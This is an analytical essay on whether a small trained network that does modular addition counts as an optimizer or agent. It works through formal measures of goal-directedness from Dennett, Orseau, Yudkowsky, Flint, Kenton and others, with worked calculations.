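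Gradient descent is a simpler example of the same point. We know every step of it, and could carry out the steps by hand for a small enough model, but it is still an optimizer. There is also a practical problem, because one reason for wanting a definition is to judge a program before it runs, and computing its behavior mechanically means running it.

Dennett had considered a version of this worry, taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians know physics so well that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. Dennett thinks it would be "intolerable" if we were believers for one another but not for them. He replies that observers are free to adopt a stance or not, but how well the stance would work is an objective fact. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But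 countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

*Real Patterns* sharpens the argument with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule. The rule is the complete physics of the grid, with no randomness or hidden variables, so anyone can predict any future state perfectly. In principle, one can build a computer inside the grid from about ten trillion cells and program it to play chess. An observer who knows the rule has the equivalent of the full source code, but she must follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to learn what someone else gets by working out White's best move. Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which trump those from the intentional stance, but that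 the extra power usually requires an unmanageable amount of computation.

This is a good answer for the chess program. The source code gives the auditor more accuracy, but it doesn't make the short description longer or less true. The objection succeeds only against definitions that refer to what a particular observer can compute, and Dennett's later standard doesn't refer to an observer.

This answer does not exclude the adding network, whose pattern is just as real for someone who has all the weights. Talk of the network's goals added nothing because a goal-free description was equally short and accurate, and an observer could give that description without seeing the weights. Nobody has such a description for chess. But Dennett's standard also counts descriptions that no one has thought of, so if there is an undiscovered short, goal-free rule for strong chess moves, talk of the chess program's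 goals adds nothing either. Such a rule seems unlikely to exist. Even so, it would be odd for a mathematical fact about chess to determine whether a program that searches through moves is an optimizer.

The short program that adds by searching through candidate answers shows the problem more clearly, because arithmetic predicts its answers just as it predicts the network's. A condition that requires a goal description to beat every other description therefore rejects a system that certainly runs a search. We could relax the condition and require only that using the goal description take less work than following the mechanism.

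| System | Work to predict one answer by following the mechanism | Work if we suppose that it wants the right sum |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One lookup | One addition, at most one subtraction |
| Search program | 113 candidates to score | The same |
| Trained network | More than 200,000 multiplications | The same |

Now the search program passes and the lookup table fails, as they should. But the network passes by a far wider margin than the program, and would do so whether or not it ran a search. The saving measures how roundabout a mechanism is, and a calculation can be very roundabout without comparing candidates.

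## Can predicting behaviour tell an agent from a device?

Dennett compared the stances informally, by asking which one gives useful predictions for the least work. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalizes the comparison by calculating the probability that a system is an agent from a record of its inputs and outputs. The calculation ignores the mechanism, so an indirect internal process does not raise that probability. For the adding network, however, the result depends almost entirely on which competing descriptions we include.

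### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by a function it optimizes. We can describe any physical system either way, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed behavior more probable.

Each candidate device rule d has a prior weight w(d), and the weights add up to 1. The rule assigns a probability to the observed outputs y, given the inputs x. The weighted average over all the rules is

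D = Σ w(d) P(y | x, d).

Each candidate utility function u likewise has a weight w(u). An agent with this utility takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over every ε from 0 to 1 allows for agents that make mistakes, and the total for agents is

A = Σ w(u) P(y | x, u).

If we start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = A / (A + D).

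The weights can favor simplicity. For example, a description ℓ bits long can have the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and a go program. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the curve directly. We can describe the thermostat about equally simply by the rule that it starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or by the goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting. The go program is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays at a high level even without the tree search that the full program adds. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of weights, while the goal of winning at go is very easy to state. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a system can be a strong candidate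 for the intentional stance even if it only reacts to its inputs.

Their agents are therefore not the same as optimizers in the narrow sense. A network that chose good moves without comparing any would still be an agent on this account. The go example has to stay informal, because the formula compares each move with the best one, and nobody can compute the best move in a typical go position.

### A triangle among balloons

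Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The experimenter, not a mechanism inside the triangle, supplied its moves. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

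The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
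| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Most of these results agree with common sense. The direct trip to the magenta balloon favors an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. Even the slow trip to the blue balloon favors an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The other results show how much depends on the choice of candidates. For the triangle that changed its destination, Orseau and colleagues used a richer set of agents that could switch goals. With agents that keep a single goal, the loss was 92.14, and the device would have won. For the triangle that followed the walls, they remark that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but this goal was not among the four. The method only compares agents with devices, so it classified the random moves as a device with 92% probability,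 even though guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have given a loss of 138.6, lower than either description.

### The adding network as a device

None of the papers discussed here considers the modular-addition network, so the figures for it below are new calculations from their formulas.

Suppose first that a device is a table with a separate entry for each pair of inputs, much as the gridworld devices had a separate entry for each context. Before we observe an entry, all 113 answers are equally likely, so encoding the network's answers takes 87,087 bits, as many as listing them outright. For the agent description, we can write the goal as "c == (a + b) % 113", where c is the network's answer. This takes 144 bits at eight bits per character, and allowing for possible mistakes adds about 14 more. The agent description is therefore far shorter, at about 158 bits.

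Now suppose a device can also be a short program. The program "(a + b) % 113" takes 104 bits, or 118 with the same allowance for mistakes. This favours the device over the agent by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one.

| Device descriptions allowed | Bits for the device | Bits for the agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's weights, at 32 bits each | Over 6,000,000 | 158 | Agent |
| A table with one entry per pair | 87,087 | 158 | Agent |
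| Short programs | 118 | 158 | Device |

A different programming language would change the 40 bits but not the reason for the gap. The rule for the correct answer is already a complete device description, and the goal consists of that rule plus a comparison with c.

The argument about AlphaGo's policy network relies on comparing a goal with a list of weights, as in the first row. The adding network would also count as an agent under this comparison, although one line of arithmetic describes it better. Nobody knows a comparably short and fast rule for go or chess.

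Orseau and colleagues consider avoiding the problem by allowing every possible program as a device. They note that the device programs then include a general-purpose planner, which takes any goal and works out the best action. We can turn any agent into a device by attaching its goal to this planner, so the device description is longer by at most the length of the planner. We can also turn any deterministic program into an agent whose goal is to output whatever the program outputs, which adds only a few characters. The shortest device and agent descriptions of a deterministic system therefore always differ by less than some fixed number of bits, which depends on the programming language and not on the system. If an agent description beats the device descriptions we considered by tens of thousands of bits, as in the second row of the table, we have probably left out a good device description.

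A planner that considers every possible game of go would be short to write down but impossible to run. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalizes a device for its computing time. But this prior does not penalize agents for the time their planning takes, so "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they propose, for example, doubling the length counted against each goal. These changes still don't favour describing the adding network as an agent, because its one-line program is both short and fast.

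### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. It does not compare this prediction with one that treats the system as a device.

We first choose a decision to explain and a utility function. An agent might pursue this utility with any degree of competence, so the measure considers a whole range of predicted behaviors. For each level of expected utility that is possible, it takes the most random behavior that achieves this level, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. When there is only one decision, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent pursues it. The score is

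max over β of the average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)],

where P(action) is the predicted probability of the action that the system actually takes and n is the number of available actions. This is the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the right direction a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give log ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behavior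 perfectly. The paper notes that one could make such scores negative instead.

For the adding network, the decision is which of 113 answers to give, and the utility is 1 for the correct sum and 0 otherwise. The network is always right, so with a very large β the predicted probability of each of its answers is close to 1, and the average log probability approaches zero. Random guessing gives log(1/113) = −4.73. The network therefore scores 4.73, the highest possible score for a choice among 113 answers. A lookup table with the correct answers and the program that searches through all the candidates also score 4.73, because the formula uses only their answers.

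The score also depends heavily on problem size. A perfect network for addition modulo 7 would score only 1.95, and the adding network scores almost seven times as high as the perfect mouse. The paper interprets the score as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal rather than acting at random, and larger problems leave room for more evidence. In one of its experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. Enlarging the goal region lowered the optimal agent's score for reaching it, because more ways of behaving would then do well. On this reading, 4.73 is a fair measure of how unlikely the network's answers are to be correct by chance.

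### Choosing what to measure

Often we don't know what utility function a system might have. For this case, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* chooses some target variables, considers every utility function that depends only on them, and takes the highest score. That score depends heavily on which variables are chosen, as we can see by comparing the adding network with a table of random answers and a program that always answers 7.

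| System | Target: whether the answer is correct | Target: the answer alone | Target: the inputs and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 4.73 | 0 | 4.73 |
| Correct lookup table | 4.73 | 0 | 4.73 |
| Table of random answers | About 0 | About 0 | 4.73 |
| Program that always answers 7 | 0 | 4.73 | 4.73 |

If the utility can depend only on the answer, the network scores zero, because it gives all 113 answers equally often and no fixed preference among them helps predict its output. The program that always answers 7 gets the maximum score. If the utility can depend on both the inputs and the answer, every deterministic system gets the maximum, because the behavior-copying objective is then allowed.

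The paper acknowledges this last problem. It states that with a flexible enough class of utility functions, all deterministic behavior is maximally goal-directed with respect to the system's own actions. It would therefore not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes. The proposed solution is to choose targets that exclude the system's actions, such as where an agent ends up on a grid. (Another option, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is to penalize complicated utility functions.)

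This solution works for the mouse because its movements affect whether it gets the cheese. The adding network's answer has no further effect unless someone connects the network to something else. The only sensible target is a correct answer, which we get from the training objective, so the high score in the first column shows that training succeeded.

Leaving out an important variable causes the opposite error, a misleadingly low score. The paper proves that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high on those variables as on the outcome. This reduces the risk of missing a long-term goal, because someone who suspects a system of planning for next week can look for signs of it in the system's effects tomorrow.

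The score also depends on which situations we observe. A network that has memorized the 30% of pairs in its training set and guesses on the rest scores 4.73 on the training pairs but only 0.84 on all pairs. The paper warns that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. It suggests that interventions might help to separate true goals from spurious ones, and that reading a network's algorithm could have advantages over measuring its behavior. In 2024 the paper described behavioral measures as more practical because methods for reading networks were still at an early stage, though Nanda and colleagues had already recovered most of the adding network's algorithm.

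### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems behave exactly as a perfectly rational agent would. They allow an observer to attribute both a goal and beliefs to a system, so the system might act rationally for an environment quite different from its real one. They represent the beliefs and the goal together as an imagined environment with a success signal. A system is optimal if no other behavior has a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

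Every system is optimal for some environment of this kind, such as one where success is impossible whatever the system does. We might therefore require an environment in which the system's behavior is the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system meets this stricter condition if and only if it is deterministic.

Half of the proof shows that random behavior can't be uniquely optimal. If a system acts at random, we can describe it as a mixture of other behaviors. Its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. The other half constructs, for any given deterministic system, an environment where only that system's behavior is optimal, because any deviation leads to a "doom" environment where success is impossible.

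Suppose a game shows a player random pairs of numbers. Each time the player gives the same answer as the adding network, the player has a 50% chance of succeeding but never learns whether they have. Any other answer makes success impossible from then on. Only a player who always answers as the network does is sure to succeed eventually. The same game would work for a network with random weights if that network's answers were used instead.

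McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and direct it at the approach of Orseau and colleagues. If every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem, then an observer can't identify optimal systems by any special feature of their behavior. This challenges the approach without refuting it, because Orseau and colleagues don't weight every goal equally. The doom environment contains a full specification of the system's behavior, so a prior that favors short descriptions gives an agent description based on it no advantage over a device description. The theorem does show that any distinction between agents and devices has to come from how goals are weighted, since every deterministic system is optimal for some goal.

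The same system usually fits many different combinations of goals and beliefs. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength, because taking the intentional stance is a choice that can be made in several ways. They concede that their framework doesn't yet determine which attribution is better or more natural, or explain why the stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer depends on limits on what a system can compute. With such limits, the theorem can fail. For example, a driver with no memory can't tell whether he has already passed an exit, so the only optimal policy available to him may be to decide at random whether to turn off.

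### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that the earlier measures confuse goal-directedness with performance. A weak chess player may try as hard as a strong one. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by

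(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the system's average reward, R₀ is the reward from acting at random, and R* is the reward it would get by making full use of its capabilities.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate how well it could do on the tower. With three blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, two random blocks average 15 cm together and the two tallest average 16.25 cm. A model that could measure perfectly but built towers averaging 16 cm would score 0.8, because it gained 1 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.25 cm.

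Most of the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their capabilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something besides task difficulty.

The adding network has only one task, so its capability is its accuracy at that task, and it scores 1. The lookup table also scores 1, as does the network that has memorized only 30% of the pairs, because it always performs as well as it can. The measure is informative for language models because they can do something in one setting and fail to do it in another, whereas the adding network has only one setting.

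### Predicting behavior in new situations

We may want to infer a system's goals or beliefs from its past behavior to predict what it will do in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on such predictions. They generously assume that the agent chooses what it believes is best, that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where we observe it, and that we can observe the utility it maximizes.

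Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. We have seen the results of both treatments for patients with high and with normal blood pressure. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure high. They construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far. In one, treatment 0 helps 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 helps 80%. In the other, treatment 0 helps 80% and treatment 1 helps 40%. The system could have learned either model, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

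We can also calculate how much the observations limit what the system could prefer. In the original population, 40% of patients had high blood pressure. Treatment 1 helped all of them, and treatment 0 helped half. Nobody has observed the other 60% with high blood pressure, so the system might believe anything about how they would respond. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system believes that treatment 1 helps only the observed 40%, while treatment 0 helps 20% plus all of the unobserved 60%. Its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observations would let us exclude a treatment only if one of these numbers were above zero.

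Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any action. The predictions also get worse if the agent maximizes something that only resembles the utility we observe. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the observed result is good, the limits in the medical example widen to −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how they are related, we can't predict anything. The maze agent that goes to red objects instead of doors is an example. These problems don't arise for the adding network, because we have already observed its answer to every possible input.

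### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such measures show only how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it, not an objective property of the system.

Some of their arguments vary the mouse example. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random and optimal behavior again look the same. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect, which seems right for the missing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. This is true but not very damaging, because a test that no behavior can pass gives no information about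 that goal.

Their argument about the level of detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. To distinguish these goals, we need to put the mouse in situations where they lead to different behavior, and we can always think of a more detailed goal that we haven't yet excluded. The adding network has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so we can test them all. Its goal might be to give the correct sum, the answer that training rewarded, or the answer with the largest sum of cosines. All three goals require the same output on every pair, so no test of the network's behavior could favor one over the others.

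Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect internal evidence to settle the matter, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the fault may lie with the classifiers. The experiment also gives little reason to think that weights can't reveal what a network does. Nanda and colleagues recovered the adding network's algorithm from its weights, using a very different method.

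The calculations for the adding network partly support Rajcic and Søgaard. Whether the network is an agent or a device depends on the permitted descriptions, and its goal-directedness depends on the target variables. But once we fix these choices, the result is a matter of fact, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get 4.73.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioral tests with internal ones for two reasons. An agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal.

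Researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of its attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its moves that were not optimal, 75% went toward the key. A test that recorded only whether the model reached the goal would have missed these detours.

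Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers on the model's internal activity. The classifiers could recover a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, even when they were not optimal for the real grid. This is evidence about what information the model has that would be hard to get from behavior alone, but it doesn't show that the model compares possible routes. In the adding network, the same technique could recover the position of the correct sum on each dial, because the network computes that position on the way to its answer.

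## Do improvement, robustness or adaptation make the network an optimizer?

Orseau and colleagues test how well a goal describes what a system did. Other accounts depend on what would have happened without the system, after a disturbance, or if the system's outputs had different effects. The adding network does far better than chance, but with its weights fixed it doesn't recover from disturbances or adapt when its outputs have different effects. It does both only if we count the training process as part of the system.

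### Improvement over chance

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process has hit. We rank the possible outcomes by preference and count those at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power in bits is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

Someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes therefore scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. When the network answers 13 to 55 and 71, it picks the single best of 113 possible answers, so it scores log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. A correct lookup table and the program that searches through all the candidates score the same. This score also equals the network's maximum entropy goal-directedness of 4.73, converted from natural logarithms to bits.

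The score depends on what we count as one outcome. If the outcome is the whole table of 12,769 answers, the network scores about 87,000 bits. Yudkowsky notes a similar ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers optimized once but which has to optimize each game separately. We could likewise credit training with 87,000 bits, exerted once, or each forward pass with 6.8 bits, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide the credit.

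The measure also needs a standard of comparison. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates it with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some default action. The network's score for a right answer varies widely with the default we choose.

| Default | Chance that the default gets a random pair right | Score for a right answer |
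|---|---|---|
| All 113 answers equally likely | 0.9% | 6.8 bits |
| A network that memorized 30% of the pairs and guesses on the rest | 30.6% | 1.7 bits |
| Another fully trained network | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 bits |

In the discussion of that post, one commenter objected that for someone who knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. Another replied that the default probabilities assume that no optimizer is present, so learning how an optimizer works doesn't change them. That answers the objection, but we still have to say what would happen without an optimizer, which a third commenter considered "the entire problem". The same commenter called the measure "behaviorist" because it ignores how a system reached an outcome. By this measure, pressing a button that brings about the best possible world shows vastly more optimization power than pressing the button next to it that delivers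 a taco, though neither is harder to press.

For Yudkowsky, a high score isn't enough to justify the intentional stance, because any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that string. He also requires that attributing a preference shorten our description of what we observe, and that no better description leave out optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails the second requirement, because we can just say that it always lands heads. The network fails it too, because we can just say that it always outputs the sum. His full account therefore excludes the network, although the bits alone would make it an optimizer. It also excludes the search program, which always outputs the sum too.

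Yudkowsky calls the second requirement epistemic, since minds as powerful as Nozick's Martians might not need the intentional stance. One of his readers went further, citing a program that plays provably correct checkers. The reader argued that checkers requires no optimization power because a computer can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another reader replied that a problem is still an optimization problem after we know the solution. The reply seems right, because gradient descent is likewise still an optimizer even though we know every step of it.

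### Bottle caps and livers

If we dropped these extra requirements and said that a system optimizes whatever would go much worse without it, we would have to call a bottle cap an optimizer. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) discusses this example, one of two counterexamples from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. The cap keeps water in a bottle. It scores well because the water molecules have far more possible arrangements spread inside and outside the bottle than all inside it, but the cap is only a rigid object that someone designed for this purpose.

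Filan's other example is the liver. A person whose liver failed would soon stop earning money, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would earn the person much more. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing the person's bank balance. This example is harder to dismiss than the cap, because a liver has no description as short as "a rigid piece of plastic".

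The same problem arises for the parts of the adding network. If we set every number in its embedding to zero, the network gives the same answer to every pair, and its accuracy falls to 1 in 113. Judged by what happens without them, the embedding and the final weights are each responsible for nearly all of the network's success, but neither is an optimizer of sums.

Improvement over chance is still good evidence that an optimizer was involved in producing the result. Yudkowsky writes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for processes that produce them, and such a process produced the cap, the liver and the network. For the network, we already knew that this process was gradient descent.

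### Returning to a target

Flint defines an optimizing system by behavior that a bottle cap isn't capable of. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations (complete physical states of the system) from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by using gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)², starting from the estimate x = 1. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), which is −4 at the start. The program multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate, so the next estimate is 1.004. It repeats this until the slope is almost zero, at about x = 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next estimate is 2.916. The estimate then keeps falling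 until it reaches about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable mid-run.

Flint describes the basin here as every number the computer can represent, but with his step size it is smaller. From −1 the program finds the negative root, at 0 it stops immediately, and from 30 the estimates alternate between positive and negative numbers of increasing size. This isn't a problem for his account, because he expects every basin to have an edge.

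An optimizing system doesn't need a computer either. A ball in a valley qualifies because it will roll to the bottom from any starting point in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can also lift the ball over a barrier. Flint treats such differences as a matter of degree. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

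The bottle cap doesn't qualify either. The capped bottle starts and ends with the water inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If we move a molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back in. Flint counts the person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimizing system, but he doesn't say whether the liver is an optimizer. He thinks that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He would rather ask whether the whole is an optimizing system than which part is the optimizer.

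That is a reasonable way to deal with organs, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess one particular part, the network. It also leaves the class of optimizers very broad. A review of Flint's essay points out that his definition is essentially that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, and that it covers bacteria, runaway global warming and the bubbles of collapsing vacuum that some physicists have worried about. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers looking for a formal definition, accepts that simple attractors are optimizers, though "boring" ones. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case and says that no formal definition is generally accepted.

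### Does the network recover from errors?

Flint's broad definition doesn't make every trained network an optimizing system. He explicitly excludes a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images. The adding network is also feed-forward, meaning that information passes through it once, from input to output, without loops.

Flint doesn't argue for this verdict, but we can see why it holds for the adding network. If someone interrupts the run on 55 and 71 and replaces the neurons' outputs with those for 55 and 72, the final weights turn the new outputs into logits and the network's answer is 14. No later step uses the 71. The design includes a path that carries information around the neurons, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks make no significant use of it.

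Feeding the answers back into the network wouldn't make it an optimizer. If we use it to add 5 to a running total repeatedly, and someone changes the total from 10 to 12, the total will always be 2 higher than it would have been. Like the satellite, it doesn't return to its earlier path. Adding a fixed number never brings two different totals together, so no set of starting points shrinks to a smaller set of targets.

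The network still works after some kinds of damage, which could mislead us. With p = 7 and three equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer to 5 + 4 scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. We can alter the waves at these frequencies before the network adds them.

| Change | Score of the correct answer | Highest wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Delete frequency 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
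| Delete frequencies 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Reverse the sign of frequency 3 | 1 | 1.30 | −0.30 |

The network still gives the right answer after losing two of its three frequencies because any one frequency is enough to identify it. This fits a loose reading of Flint's definition, in which the correct answer is the target and the network reaches it despite the deletions, which are the disturbances. But no step in the calculation corrects the error. When we delete frequency 3, the other two contribute exactly what they did before, and the margin drops by exactly the amount frequency 3 had contributed.

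In the last row, we reverse the sign of frequency 3 instead of deleting it, and the wrong answers 1 and 3 overtake the correct answer, 2. The other two frequencies are still right, but this redundancy does not let the network detect and correct the one that disagrees. The square-root program recovers from a much wider range of wrong values because it recalculates the slope from its current value, whatever that is.

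Redundancy also has limits in the larger network, which does no better than guessing when its five frequencies are removed. If p is 113 and only one frequency of weight 1 remains, the formula still ranks the correct answer first, but by a margin of only 0.0015, so a little noise could change the ranking.

Internal search and recovery from errors don't always go together either. Suppose the program that adds by scoring every candidate from 0 to 112 stores the best candidate so far and its score. For 55 and 71, the correct answer is 13. If someone changes the stored candidate to 50 without changing its score before the program reaches 13, the program will replace 50 with 13 when it gets there. If someone makes the change after that, no later candidate will score higher, and the program will return 50. The program searches throughout the run but couldn't recover from this error during most of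 it.

### Adapting to different effects

The review of Flint's essay argues that his definition leaves out learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

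Their running example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. When the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left. The mouse will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time.

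The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for instance by learning from many trials. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish lasting changes that a system can adapt to from single-trial interference that it can't anticipate.

To try this on the adding network, we have to give its answers some effect. Suppose a display shows each answer, and a payoff depends on whether the displayed sum is correct. We then rewire the display to show one more than the number it receives. A system that wanted the payoff and knew about the rewiring would answer 12 when given 55 and 71, so that the display showed the correct sum, 13. The network still answers 13, so the display shows 14.

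The lookup table would also output 13. So would the search program, since its rule for scoring candidates doesn't include the display. The search program therefore fails the adaptation test, even though it is an optimizer in the narrow sense.

A network could also receive information about the payoff as an input. Suppose we trained one to add three numbers, a, b and s, and used s to indicate that the display must now show a + b + s. While the display worked normally, this network would change its answers whenever the payoff changed, without any change to its weights. To deal with such cases, Kenton and colleagues check whether a system still responds to changes in the payoff when its output is cut off from its effects. The mouse would have no reason to switch sides if its choice no longer affected where it went. The three-number network would keep changing its answers with s even if the display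 were stuck at 0 and no answer could earn anything. It fails the check because it is following a rule about three numbers.

This improves on asking whether a goal fits what a system did. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could count the rock as an agent, since it considers only actual behavior, and that it has little to compress when a system makes a single binary choice. They also note that Flint does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an experimenter who can make every relevant change will correctly identify a system's decisions and the objectives they serve. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real learning systems do only approximately.

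### Is training part of the system?

The answers on robustness and adaptation change if we include the computer that trains the network. Flint counts a computer running gradient descent as an optimizing system, whose target states are those in which its memory holds the best solution. If someone scrambled some of the network's weights halfway through training, the later steps would probably bring the loss down again, perhaps with a different set of frequencies. Different frequencies would not count against the system's robustness, since a tree that loses a branch can also grow to full size in a different shape.

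Recovery isn't certain, because a neural network's loss can have many valleys, whereas the function in Flint's example has only one. The basin seems wide, since all five networks Nanda and colleagues trained from different random weights learned to add. But it also depends on the training method, because their networks did not grok without regularization.

Training also adapts to the rewired display. If we compute the loss from what the display shows and train again, gradient descent should produce a network that answers 12. Learning a + b − 1 is no harder than learning a + b, because the two tasks differ only in how we label the outputs. Training also passes the check with the stuck display. When the display is stuck, changing the weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero whatever the target is.

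Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They consider the training process an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt. They treat thermostats similarly. If a heater started to cool the room instead, an existing thermostat would keep operating it as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

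| System | Recovers if someone overwrites a value | Adapts if its answers have different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No |
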